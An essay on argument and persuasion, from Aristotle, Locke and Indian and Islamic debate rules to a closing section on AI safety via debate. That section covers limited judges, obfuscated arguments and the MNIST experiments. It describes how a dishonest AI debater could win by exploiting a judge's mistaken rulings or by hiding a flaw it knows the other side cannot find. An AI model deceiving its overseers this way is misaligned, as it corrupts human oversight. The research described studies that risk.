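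Spranzi borrows an example from Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on the *Topics*. Geometers assume that there are points, which have no parts. Suppose somebody denies this. They will probably grant that whatever is limited has a limit, and that the limit is different from the thing it limits. A line is limited, and its limit cannot be a surface or a solid, so it must be a point. The geometer has now argued for an assumption of geometry, using only premises that a sceptic about points would find it odd to reject.

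Spranzi contrasts this with the views of modern theorists who claim Aristotle as a predecessor. Douglas Walton holds that a persuasion dialogue starts from whatever the other party happens to be committed to. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst want discussion to resolve a difference of opinion under rules that both sides accept. Spranzi objects that two people can settle a disagreement without either being in a better position to know the answer.

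This seems right, but it raises a problem for Spranzi's own account. If it doesn't matter whether accepted premises are true, why should anyone trust what follows from them? Spranzi answers by assuming that the experts and majorities who accept these premises are reasonable and well informed. But assuming that people are well informed about something more or less means assuming that their beliefs about it tend to be true.

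Dow (2021), in *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle*, makes that link explicit, holding that better accredited premises provide stronger evidence. He begins with a puzzle about *Topics* I.2, where Aristotle recommends his method for training, for "encounters" with ordinary people and for the philosophical sciences, including the discussion of their first principles. Dow compares this to a Swiss army knife and asks how one skill could serve all these purposes, since salespeople do not generally make the best scientists.

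He answers that the dialectician always finds the most reputable premises bearing on a question, works out which of them each answer would force us to reject, and compares the losses. One of his examples is whether people who act against their better judgement know they are doing wrong. Accepted opinions count against both "yes" and "no". We may be able to keep them all by distinguishing between having knowledge and using it. If not, we should prefer the answer that saves most of them, or the weightiest. Aristotle compares someone who has worked through the difficulties to a judge who has heard both parties. First principles need similar treatment, because a science cannot argue for the principles on which all its arguments depend.

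On Dow's reading, the dialectician in an encounter helps an ordinary person make the same sort of progress. The premises have to be the person's own beliefs because the speaker has no authority as a teacher. Dow is answering Robin Smith, who thinks accepted premises are merely things people think, and that Aristotle wants lists of them so that a speaker can pick ones a particular listener will grant. Dow replies that Aristotle elsewhere uses "what is similar to the truth" as another name for an accepted premise. He also points out that Aristotle's stated aim is to change people's minds where they seem to us to be mistaken, a more modest aim than being able to change them in any direction.

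Dow may well be right about what Aristotle hoped for, but "seem to us" leaves the decision to the speaker, who may be mistaken. Dow also argues that a rational listener will give up a view only for premises more reputable than the view itself. But persuasion requires only that the premises *look* more reputable to the listener. A speaker who is wrong or dishonest can choose from the same lists of opinions in the same way. Only the rules of the exchange or someone else present could stop him.

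### How an orator builds the argument

An orator's audience mostly just listens, so the orator has to guess what it would grant. In the *Rhetoric* (II.22), Aristotle says the speaker should start only from accepted opinions held by the judges or by people whose authority they recognise, and most of the judges should have no doubt that the opinions are of this kind. The speaker should not trace the reasoning too far back or spell out what is obvious. Aristotle thinks this is why uneducated speakers often do better with crowds than educated ones, who like to lay down general principles.

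The resulting argument is an *enthymeme*, the orator's version of a deduction. In Aristotle's example, a speaker who wants to prove that Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for a prize need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown and listeners add this for themselves. People now often define an enthymeme as an argument with an unstated premise, but Braet, in *The Enthymeme in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, reports no consensus on whether Aristotle thought a premise always had to be missing. Kock (2023), in *The Difference between the Rhetorical and the Philosophical Concepts of Argumentation*, thinks what matters is that the speaker assumes the premise is already in the listener's mind, whether or not it is stated. The speaker may be wrong about this. A father who argues against watching *American Pie* because it is vulgar may have children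 who consider vulgarity a point in its favour.

Aristotle also expects the orator to choose among the facts. A speaker who praises Achilles should mention that he killed Hector, and one who attacks somebody should look for that person's disgraceful deeds. Aristotle says "real or imaginary" in both cases. So the orator finds out what the audience believes, picks the beliefs and facts that lead to the desired conclusion, and leaves out the rest. Leaving out the Olympic crown does no harm because the listeners know about it, but leaving out something they don't know can do harm.

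### True premises and a false conclusion

Suppose Colin, who owns the Ashdown driving school, gives a talk to parents at a sixth-form college. The parents want their children to pass the driving test first time, and they trust the official figures. Colin reminds them that the town has two driving schools, Ashdown and Birch, whose pupils all take the same test at the same centre. He adds that, according to the official figures, each school entered 100 pupils last year, and 66 of Ashdown's passed, compared with 52 of Birch's. He stops there, and the parents conclude that their children would have a better chance with Ashdown.

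Everything Colin said is true. He did not mention that Birch specialises in people who have already failed.

| | Ashdown: passed | Birch: passed |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 63 of 90 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Failed before | 3 of 10 (30%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| All pupils | 66 of 100 (66%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Birch had a higher pass rate than Ashdown among beginners and also among people who had failed before. Its overall pass rate is lower only because most of its pupils had failed before, and such pupils usually fail again. The parents' children are beginners, so if last year is a fair guide and the two schools' beginners are otherwise alike, the children have an 80 per cent chance of passing with Birch and a 70 per cent chance with Ashdown.

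A valid deduction cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the parents must have added the premise that the two schools teach similar pupils. They supplied it themselves, just as Aristotle's audience supplies the Olympic crown, but it was false and Colin knew it. One could also treat their reasoning as a judgement of likelihood. Ashdown is then a sensible bet for someone who knows only the totals, until they see the whole table. Further facts might reverse the answer again, for instance if Birch turns nervous beginners away. Colin cannot tell the parents everything, but he could have told them the one thing he knew that would have changed their minds.

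It is hard to say which of Aristotle's rules Colin has broken. His stated premises really are accepted, so they are not contentious in the ordinary way, and Aristotle thought the trick in contentious premises was usually obvious even to people who are slow to understand. Aristotle also complains about speakers who rouse the jury's anger or pity, which he compares to bending a ruler just before using it. In *Aristotle on Rhetoric and Teaching*, Dow (2024) takes the point to be that a speaker should want a verdict that vindicates his case, and a jury whose judgement he has distorted cannot provide one. Aristotle therefore approves of courts that forbid speakers to stray from the subject. But Colin kept to the subject, and the parents were calm and reasoned well from the information they had, yet their verdict does not vindicate Ashdown. The simplest remedy would have been to invite the owner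 of Birch.

### Locke's four arguments

John Locke distrusted several ways of winning agreement. In Book IV of Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he lists four sorts of argument that people use to get others to assent, or at least "to silence their opposition":

- *Ad verecundiam* (to modesty): citing eminent people, so that it seems arrogant to disagree.
- *Ad ignorantiam* (to ignorance): demanding that the opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one.
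- *Ad hominem* (to the person): pressing people with consequences of their own principles or concessions. The name now usually means a personal attack, but Locke did not use it that way.
- *Ad judicium* (to judgement): using proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability.

Locke says that only arguments *ad judicium* teach us anything, because each of the others relies on some fact about the person who gives in. I may be too modest to contradict you, or unable to think of a better proof, but neither makes you right. You may also show that I am mistaken and still be mistaken yourself. Locke thinks such arguments may make me readier to receive the truth, but the truth has to come from proofs and from the nature of things. In the boiler example, Ruth's questions exposed a conflict in Daniel's answers, but only the invoices showed which answer was wrong.

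This does not make arguments *ad hominem* improper. The hymn writer Isaac Watts, who adopted and extended Locke's list, defined them as arguments built on the other person's professed principles, "whether the opinions be true or false", and noted that St Paul often used them. Longaker, in *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, finds that Locke tolerated arguments from an opponent's concessions in his own public disputes over religious toleration, and that his ethical objection was to guilt by association.

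Locke's division is less useful for Colin's argument. Pass rates are evidence, and Colin did not appeal to anyone's modesty, ignorance or prior commitments, so his argument looks like one *ad judicium*, which uses proofs drawn from the nature of things. A speaker can still mislead people with such proofs by choosing which facts to mention.

The American philosopher Henry Johnstone argued in the 1950s that Locke's preferred kind of argument is not available in philosophy, and that every valid philosophical argument is *ad hominem* in Locke's sense. To argue from the facts, both sides must agree on what would count as a fact, and philosophers often disagree about that. George Berkeley, for instance, held that physical objects exist only as ideas in minds. Samuel Johnson kicked a stone and said, "I refute it thus," but Berkeley never denied that stones feel hard when we kick them. He thought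 the hardness was an idea too. Someone who wants to refute Berkeley has to start from something he accepts and show that his position defeats itself.

Johnstone's thesis is probably too strong. Philosophers share more evidence than the Berkeley case suggests, and an argument from Berkeley's own principles would still leave him free to revise one of them. But Johnstone had in mind a conflict that the opponent cannot escape without abandoning the position, which is close to what Aristotle attempted with the man who denied the principle of non-contradiction. Johnstone later proposed that arguers should use only devices they could allow the other side to use on them. Colin fails this test, because he would hardly want Birch's owner to address the same parents and leave out whatever favoured Ashdown.

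### Everybody, or the people in the room

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, whose *The New Rhetoric* (1958) revived the academic study of rhetoric, thought that the aim of all argument is to gain an audience's agreement. They distinguished a *particular audience*, which is some definite group such as the parents at Colin's talk, from the *universal audience* of all reasonable people. They called an argument *persuasive* if the speaker claims it is valid only for a particular audience, and *convincing* if the speaker claims that every rational being should agree with it.

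The universal audience would include people who know about Birch's pupils, so Colin's argument would fail to persuade it. But as Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca recognised, speakers have to imagine this audience from what they know of other people. A speaker who has never met anyone who disagrees may sincerely think that all reasonable people agree with him. Polus, for example, was sure that everybody agreed with him about Archelaus. Imagining a universal audience is a useful way for an honest speaker to check an argument, but it cannot replace an actual opponent.

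Kock thinks philosophers have misunderstood rhetoric by defining it as argument that aims to persuade. He says the rhetorical tradition since Aristotle has mostly defined it by its subject, which is what to do. People can choose whether to build an atomic bomb, but not whether atoms exist. When we argue about an action, we appeal to several values at once, and people who share those values may rank them differently. Two citizens may care about both privacy and security and still disagree about a surveillance law without either being mistaken. On such questions, a speaker has good reason to begin from the audience's values, because the decision is supposed to reflect them.

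But decisions also depend on facts. Although the parents may decide how much they care about passing first time compared with price or a patient instructor, their values do not affect which school gets more beginners through the test. Colin cannot excuse his silence by saying that he started from those values.

### When it counts as teaching

For Aristotle, teaching in the strict sense starts from the first principles of the subject, not from the learner's opinions. Dow (2024) explains that the teacher must know the subject and that learners usually have to accept its first principles on the teacher's authority. Aristotle also claims, rather optimistically, that nobody tries to teach what is false. But he says that some people cannot be taught this way even by a speaker with the most exact knowledge, and that with them one must argue from what everyone accepts (*Rhetoric* I.1). Speakers need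 neither knowledge nor authority to argue like this, which makes such arguments useful in assemblies and courts. For the same reason, an audience that agrees with every premise cannot infer from its agreement that the speaker knows anything about the subject.

We ordinarily use "teaching" more loosely, and plenty of good teaching begins with what the pupil already thinks. The *Meno* suggests two conditions: what the teacher says should be true, and the pupil should know the things it relies on. Colin's talk arguably meets both, so we need at least one more. The argument should still convince a pupil who knew everything relevant that the teacher knows. Colin's talk fails this condition, because a question about Birch's pupils would have ruined it. The condition still allows a teacher to simplify. A physics teacher may say that heavy and light things fall at the same speed and leave out air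 resistance. If a pupil asks about feathers, the teacher will be glad to explain, and the explanation will support the lesson.

Later in the *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, then asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates lets him find the mistake himself by working out the area, which is sixteen. The boy tries three feet and gets nine. Socrates then draws four of the two-foot squares together and cuts each in half with a diagonal, so that the diagonals form a new square inside. The boy counts four halves in the new square, each with an area of two square feet, and gets eight.

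Socrates leads the boy heavily and thinks of the diagonal himself. But the boy can count the pieces in the drawing for himself, and would have noticed if they had come to nine. Even so, Socrates says that the boy has only true opinions so far, which have just been stirred up as if in a dream, and that they will become knowledge if someone asks him the same things many times and in many ways (85c-d).

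## Rules meant to keep a dispute aimed at truth

Socrates did not have to let the slave boy count the pieces for himself. He could have announced an answer or drawn the figure badly, and the boy would probably have believed him. People who argue with opponents they do not trust need protection against this, and several traditions tried to provide it with rules. The rules differ in what each side has to do, which moves are forbidden, and how the dispute ends.

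### A common task for two opponents

In the last book of the *Topics*, Aristotle sets out rules for a kind of contest held in Plato's Academy. *About Old and New Dialectic* (Krabbe and van Laar, 2007) describes the contest. One player, the *answerer*, chooses one of two contradictory claims to defend. The other, the *questioner*, asks for premises and tries to deduce the opposite claim from those the answerer grants.

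The questioner wants to refute and the answerer wants to avoid being refuted, but Aristotle says they share a task, and that anyone who hinders it is a bad partner (VIII.11). He makes an exception for people who are merely competing, because they cannot both win. Krabbe and van Laar usefully separate the players' aims from the goal of the activity. Both players may also want to learn how well the claim stands up to criticism, and they will learn that only if each plays properly.

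An answerer plays properly mostly by granting the right premises. Aristotle says he inherited no rules about this for inquiries, so he proposes his own (VIII.5). If the answerer defends the unpopular claim that pleasure is always bad, the questioner argues for the popular conclusion that some pleasures are not bad, and the answerer should refuse any premise that fewer people accept than that conclusion. An answerer who defends a popular claim should grant whatever most people believe, and also any unpopular premise that is less unpopular than the questioner's conclusion.

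This is a good exercise, but it allows some weak refutations. If nine people in ten accept a claim, one in ten accepts its opposite, and three in ten accept a premise that counts against the claim, the answerer should grant the premise. The resulting refutation gives people little reason to drop the claim, because the premise was less believable than the claim.

The answerer must also accept a generalisation once the questioner has supported it with many instances, unless he can produce a counterexample or at least an argument against it. Aristotle says that anyone who refuses without either is ill-tempered (VIII.8). Under this rule, Polus would have had trouble rejecting Socrates' definition of the foul, because Socrates supported it with bodies, colours and music, and the only counterexample Polus believed in was wrongdoing itself, which was the case in dispute.

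An answerer can block an argument in four ways, but Aristotle thinks only one of them solves it, which is to identify the premise that causes the error (VIII.10). Suppose somebody argues that whoever sits is writing, that Socrates is sitting, and therefore that Socrates is writing. Replying that Socrates is standing does not solve the argument, even if he is, because the same argument could be made about anyone who is sitting. The answerer has to reject the premise that whoever sits is writing. The other three ways are to raise an objection that merely stops this particular questioner, to complain that the questions were badly put, and, worst of all, to raise an objection that would take longer to answer than the time left.

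Questioners can spoil the task too, by asking contentious questions or by hiding what the argument depends on in a long chain of steps. Yet three chapters later Aristotle advises people in training to "conceal your procedure as darkly as you can" (VIII.14). Concealment makes some sense against an answerer who would deny an obvious truth once he saw where it led, but it also makes it harder for an honest answerer to check what he is committing himself to.

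Aristotle gives no one the job of enforcing his rules. Instead, he advises people to be careful whom they argue with, because some opponents will try anything to avoid seeming beaten. He says it is fair to try anything in return, but not good form.

### Debate for truth and debate for victory

The *Nyaya Sutra*, the founding text of an Indian school of logic and theory of knowledge, separates truth-seeking from competition by definition. Gangopadhyaya (1967), in *Nyaya philosophy*, translates it with the early commentary by Vatsyayana. The text distinguishes three kinds of debate, which Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, summarises in roughly this way:

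| | *Vada* (discussion) | *Jalpa* (disputation) | *Vitanda* (wrangling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Knowledge | Victory | Victory |
| First speaker | Defends a claim | Defends a claim | Defends a claim |
| Second speaker | Defends the opposite | Defends the opposite | Only attacks |
| Means | Rational methods | Rational methods and tricks | Rational methods and tricks |

In *vada* the two sides must actually disagree. "The self exists" and "the self does not exist" will do, but "the self is eternal" and "knowledge is not eternal" will not, because they are about different things. Each side has to support its own claim and also attack the other's, using perception, inference and the other sources of knowledge that the school recognises. The standard form of argument has five parts:

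1. Sound is not eternal.
2. This is because it is produced.
3. Things that are produced, such as a cooking pot, are not eternal.
4. Sound too is produced.
5. Therefore sound is not eternal.

The five-part form is rather long-winded, but it lets an opponent see where to object. Colin, the driving-school owner, relied on parents to assume that the two schools taught similar pupils. With this form, he would have had to say that a school with a higher overall pass rate gives a beginner a better chance, and to give an example. Someone might then have asked whether that was always true.

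*Vada* rules out quibbles, such as pretending to misunderstand a word. In the stock example, someone says that a boy has a *nava* blanket, meaning a new one. *Nava* can also mean "nine", so the quibbler objects that the boy has only one. *Vada* also rules out objections that depend on superficial resemblances. But a debater may expose a bad reason. If someone argues that sound is eternal because nobody can touch it, the opponent can reply that nobody can touch a piece of knowledge either, and knowledge does not last for ever. Keating discusses Jayanta, a ninth-century member of the school, who thought debaters should point out each other's mistakes in order to reach a proper justification, but should not claim victory because somebody is briefly lost for words.

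Vatsyayana says that *vada* continues until one side's claim is abandoned and the other's remains. He considers the objection that only the winner's arguments then matter, and replies that doubt disappears only when one side's grounds hold up and the other side's fail. If both hold up, or both fail, doubt remains. By this standard, Socrates could not establish his view just by defeating Polus's, because he would also have needed an argument for it that survived attack.

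The school allowed tricks in debate, which is odd given its interest in truth. The *Nyaya Sutra* compares *jalpa* and *vitanda*, the forms of debate that permitted them, to a fence of thorny branches around a seedling (4.2.50). Prets (2003), in *Parley reason and rejoinder*, takes their purpose to be defending the school's own ideas. Uddyotakara, a later commentator, objected that a trick may silence an opponent but never establishes anything. The Jain philosopher Hemacandra counted only *vada* as debate.

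A student who has learned something true has good reason not to give it up the first time a clever opponent baffles him, but he does not need a trick to keep it. He can admit that he has no answer and hold his belief for the time being, as Aristotle recommends for people who cannot solve Zeno's argument against motion. A thorn fence of tricks protects a false doctrine just as well as a true one, and makes it harder for those who believe the doctrine to discover that it is false.

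The competitive forms did have rules. According to a modern commentator whom Gangopadhyaya cites, the contestants explained their arguments to a jury, and a presiding official declared the winner based on the jury's verdict. The model for *vada* was a conversation between a teacher and a pupil, and what mattered was whether a participant reached certainty. Socrates offered Glaucon a similar choice between speeches with judges and questions without them. The contrast is not perfect, since Jayanta wrote a play in which a Buddhist and a member of a rival school hold a *vada* before spectators. Keating points out that two people can oppose each other in earnest while both refusing to use bad arguments.

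Keating also thinks the Nyaya rules avoid a problem with rules that aim only at agreement. Harvey Siegel and John Biro imagined a group of white racists who discuss whether one of them should vote for a black candidate. They follow every procedural rule they have accepted and agree that he should not, but their agreement justifies nothing because it rests on racist premises. *Vada* also requires premises to come from real sources of knowledge. That is a better standard, but the racists presumably think they *know* their premises, so adopting it would not help them unless someone in the group disagreed.

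### Premises only the opponent believes

Someone who attacks a thesis without offering one of his own may still be arguing seriously. Nagarjuna, who founded the Madhyamaka school of Buddhism in about the second century, argued that nothing has a fixed nature of its own, and he denied that he had a thesis. His followers later disagreed about how someone without a thesis may argue.

They disagreed over a short argument by Buddhapalita, who wrote around 500. The rival Samkhya school held that an effect already exists in its cause, so that things in a sense arise from themselves. Buddhapalita replied that a thing that already exists has no need to arise, and that if it arose anyway, it would keep arising for ever. In the sixth century Bhaviveka complained that Buddhapalita had given no proper reason and example and had not answered the obvious replies. He added that the argument, when reversed,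 suggests that things arise from something else, which Nagarjuna also denied. Bhaviveka wanted Buddhists to make independent arguments from premises that both sides accept.

In *Prasannapadā madhyamakavṛtti*, a seventh-century commentary on Nagarjuna, Candrakīrti defends Buddhapalita by arguing that a follower of Nagarjuna has no thesis to prove, so the consequences apply only to his Samkhya opponent. He adds that if a contradiction in the Samkhya's own views does not move him, a reason and an example won't either, and there is no point in arguing with a madman. Candrakīrti compares this to a lawsuit, in which a man can lose on the testimony of a witness both parties accept, or on his own words, but never on the other party's. Socrates likewise wanted to defeat Polus with Polus's own testimony.

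The Samkhya does have a reply. As Gangopadhyaya explains, the school held that things exist first in a latent state and later in a manifest one. So a Samkhya can say that to arise is to become manifest, which is not pointless for something latent. The Buddhist can then ask whether the manifest state existed beforehand as well. If it did, the original difficulty comes back, and if it did not, something has come into being that was not there before. Neither answer requires the Buddhist to believe anything about how effects arise, so Bhaviveka's demand seems too strong as a rule for refuting people. (Tibetan scholars later sorted the whole school into two camps along these lines. *Materials for a Madhyamika Critique of Foundationalism* treats this as a classification that Tibetans imposed, though with some basis in the Indian texts.)

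Bhaviveka still had a point, because an argument from the Samkhya's premises does not help a bystander who believes none of them. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali was once such a bystander. In *Deliverance from Error*, written early in the twelfth century, he describes a period when he doubted everything he had learned and looked for something certain. He found that the theologians spent most of their effort exposing their opponents' contradictions, and relied on premises taken from those opponents, which they had accepted on authority, from scripture, or because the community agreed on them. Al-Ghazali thought this was of little use to someone who accepts only what is self-evident. He allowed that it might have satisfied others, and remarked that a medicine can help one patient and harm another.

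### Different arguments for different hearers

Averroes, who wrote in Muslim Spain later in the same century, based a rule on such differences between people. His *Decisive Treatise* says that some people assent to demonstrations, some to dialectical arguments and most to rhetorical ones, and that scripture is meant for all of them. When a demonstration conflicts with the plain sense of a passage, a scholar may conclude that the passage is figurative, but he should keep this conclusion out of popular books. Otherwise ordinary readers will lose their belief in the plain sense without being able to follow the proof meant to replace it. Averroes thought al-Ghazali had done harm in this way.

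Averroes's rule addresses a real danger, but it also protects scholars who are wrong, because people cannot object to an argument they never hear. He lets those who have the demonstration decide who else is fit to hear it.

At the University of Paris around 1271, Thomas Aquinas considered whether a master should settle theological questions by reason or by authority (*Quodlibet* IV, q. 9, a. 3). Aquinas says it depends on the purpose of the disputation. If the aim is to remove doubt about *whether* something is so, the master should cite authorities that his opponent accepts. He should use the Old Testament with Jews, and only the New Testament with Manichaeans, who reject the Old. With Greek Christians he can use both, along with the Church teachers they recognise. If the opponent accepts no authorities, the master has to fall back on natural reason.

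In the schools the aim is to help students understand *how* a claim is true, so the master needs reasons that get to the root of it. If he only cites authorities, Aquinas says, the students will be certain that the claim is true but will go away empty. Like the slave boy, they would have true opinions without understanding, and they might be worse off than he was, because he had at least counted the pieces himself.

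Aquinas is unusually open about choosing premises to suit the opponent, and he does not claim that this teaches anyone why the conclusion is true. In both kinds of disputation, though, the master seems to know the answer before he starts. Aquinas asks how to bring other people to that answer, and does not discuss here how they might show the master that he is mistaken.

### Who has to prove what

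Islamic scholars developed a more even-handed procedure in a discipline called *adab al-bahth*, roughly "the proper conduct of inquiry". Shams al-Din al-Samarqandi wrote its founding treatise in the late thirteenth century. A *claimant* puts forward a thesis and has to prove it. A *questioner* may respond in three main ways, which we can illustrate by imagining that the owner of Birch had come to Colin's talk.

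She could object to a premise. Colin's argument depends on the two schools having similar pupils, and she could ask him to prove that they do, perhaps adding that she takes a lot of people who have failed before. She does not have to prove the premise false. Or she could attack the proof as a whole by showing that the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion, such as that a hospital for minor injuries must have better surgeons than one for major injuries because more of its patients survive. Or she could use the figures for first attempts to offer a proof of the opposite conclusion. They then swap roles, and Colin may question her premises.

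Many later writers also forbade a questioner to argue against a premise before the claimant had tried to support it, because otherwise both sides would be proving things at once and nobody could keep track of which side had to prove what. The dispute ends when the claimant can no longer answer or reaches premises that the questioner has to accept.

The rules of *adab al-bahth* deal with Colin better than Aristotle's do. Aristotle's answerer can refuse a premise, but these rules also let the other side bring in new evidence, and they specify who must defend it. They still depend on what the questioner knows. If Birch's owner did not know how many of her pupils were beginners, Colin could answer every objection and still be wrong.

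### What the conversation is for

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe gave the best-known modern classification of dialogues in 1995. They distinguish six main types, which Krabbe and van Laar describe by where each starts and what it is supposed to achieve:

- *Persuasion* starts from conflicting opinions and should resolve the issue on its merits.
- *Inquiry* starts from an open problem and should produce knowledge.
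- *Deliberation* starts from a need to act and should produce a sensible decision.
- *Negotiation* starts from conflicting interests and should produce a deal.
- *Information-seeking* starts when one person knows something that another wants to know.
- *Eristic* dialogue, which includes the quarrel, starts from antagonism. Each side tries to defeat the other, and at best they end up on a new footing.

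"Persuasion" here means that each side tries to change the other's mind and tests the other's arguments. Polus was not doing this, and Ruth's conversation with Daniel is a better example than her speech to the residents. A conversation can change type halfway through. When Daniel went to find the invoices, he and Ruth briefly stopped trying to persuade each other and looked something up, which helped their argument. It is different when one person starts using tricks. Krabbe and van Laar note that a single participant can make a discussion eristic even if it began as something else.

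They also compare these types with Aristotle's. His contentious arguments belong to eristic dialogue, and his didactic ones often belong to information-seeking. They find nothing in his scheme for people who reason together to discover a proof rather than present one they already have.

People might argue better if they were told to seek agreement instead of victory. *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise* (Felton and Crowell, 2022) tested part of this idea with 157 pairs of people who disagreed about capital punishment. The novices were 162 first-year college students, and the experienced arguers were 78 law students and 74 doctoral students in science. Each pair argued by online chat to prepare for writing an essay, with randomly assigned instructions either to try to reach consensus or to try to persuade each other. The researchers then classified what people did in each message,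 without seeing which instruction the pair had received.

Pairs who were seeking consensus spent more time reviewing where they agreed and qualifying their positions, which is roughly what they had been told to do. Novices who were trying to persuade put forward new claims more often than any other group, and tended to change the subject instead of answering the point their partner had just made. Felton and Crowell say this looked more like a quarrel than like the experienced group's persuasion dialogues.

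The experienced arguers made new claims about equally often under both instructions. They were also more likely than the novices to ask their partner to explain an argument, to restate it, and to establish what their partner accepted. In one persuasion dialogue, a woman the researchers call Yasmin revised her arguments about unfairness and deterrence when her partner made good points against them. So trying to win did not stop these people from listening. But they were older and had chosen careers that involve arguing, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from practice.

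Felton and Crowell acknowledge that they did not measure learning, though people sometimes conclude from such work that seeking consensus teaches more than seeking to win. They also left out of their statistics how often people withdrew an argument, one of the things we would most like to know, because the figures were too skewed to analyse. The case for learning rests on earlier studies, whose results are mixed. In a 2009 study by Felton and colleagues, middle-school science pupils learned more when they deliberated than when they tried to persuade. But Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz found in 2010 that undergraduates who were trying to persuade were more competitive and also did more critical reasoning. In 2016 Thiebach and colleagues found that people who look for common ground may accept ideas without examining them, much as some judges in Carro and colleagues' panels started out right but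 gave up their answers.

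## AI debate and what its reward pays for

Felton and Crowell could simply tell people what to aim for. Developers shape an AI system mostly by rewarding it, so what the two sides of an AI debate aim for depends on what earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
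3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The last feature makes the game *zero-sum*. AI debate combines parts of the two procedures that Socrates offered Glaucon, the outside judge from one and the step-by-step exchange from the other.

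In the holiday example, Alice opened with Alaska and Bob with Bali. If the traveller could rank any two destinations correctly, the debate could end after those two answers. Bob could beat any answer but the best by naming somewhere better, so Alice would have to open with the best. But the traveller had forgotten about passports, and might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and equally sure of Alaska after Alice's objection. The debate therefore ends when one debater resigns because it thinks nothing it could add would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels confident.

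Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska, and Bob would win even if Hawaii is better than both. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply rather than covering everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. A traveller might learn more from an ordinary conversation, but the purpose of the game is to train the debaters. After training, a developer can ask for an opening answer and skip the debate.

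Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Neither has to defend a false answer, as a barrister might have to, but experimenters often assign one debater the wrong side to test whether a liar can win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a photograph of a cat, which two debaters can see and the judge cannot. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, and neither can fake it. Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing that the photograph shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie that fits the first. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest side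 tended to win, even though the players usually slowed down the judge's questions to give the liar a chance. A photograph is a favourable case, because a lie about one part of it soon conflicts with other parts. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They treat their central claim as something to test in each setting.

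### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues studied how much a weak judge could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a computer program that can do only a limited amount of work. Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, usually counts work as manageable if it grows *polynomially* with the length n of the question, for example like n² or n³. Work that grows like 2ⁿ doubles with every extra symbol and soon becomes impractical.

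A judge limited to polynomial time can, on its own, answer only the questions it can solve within that limit. If one AI system may propose a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, just as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. If a second system may reply, the first has to find a statement that no reply can refute, and each further turn adds another layer of this kind. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the size of the question, best play on both sides gives the right answer to any question in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

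For example, suppose Alice claims in such a debate that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then split her count into two parts, and Bob chooses which part to challenge.

| Alice defends | She splits it into | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
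| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. The judge only had to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. Because the parts must add up to the total, a false total means at least one part is false, and Bob can find it. If Alice had said six and split her count correctly, Bob would have had no false part to find. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below a million takes about twenty rounds.

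In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that step. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits (20 to find the step and 3 to check it). They proved that, for every problem efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

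Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and for a large range, finding out may take an enormous amount of counting. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 method can fail when debaters have limited power, because one may produce an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument whose flaw the other cannot feasibly find.

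The results also assume a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge believes that 15 is prime. Alice can then win by answering seven. If she gives the correct answer, six, Bob can beat her by steering the debate to 15. Perfect debaters work out the answer that follows from the judge's rulings on small questions, and that answer is true only if the rulings are correct. Reading only 23 bits saves the judge a great deal of time, but the whole verdict then depends on one small ruling being correct.

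### Six pixels of a digit

In 2018 language models were not good enough to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels from the strokes of each digit. When the experimenters picked the pixels at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The program arguing for the right digit won 88.9 per cent of the debates.

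Part of this improvement came from the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and the judge chose among all ten, the judge was right 74.4 per cent of the time, which is a fairer figure to compare with 59.4 per cent.

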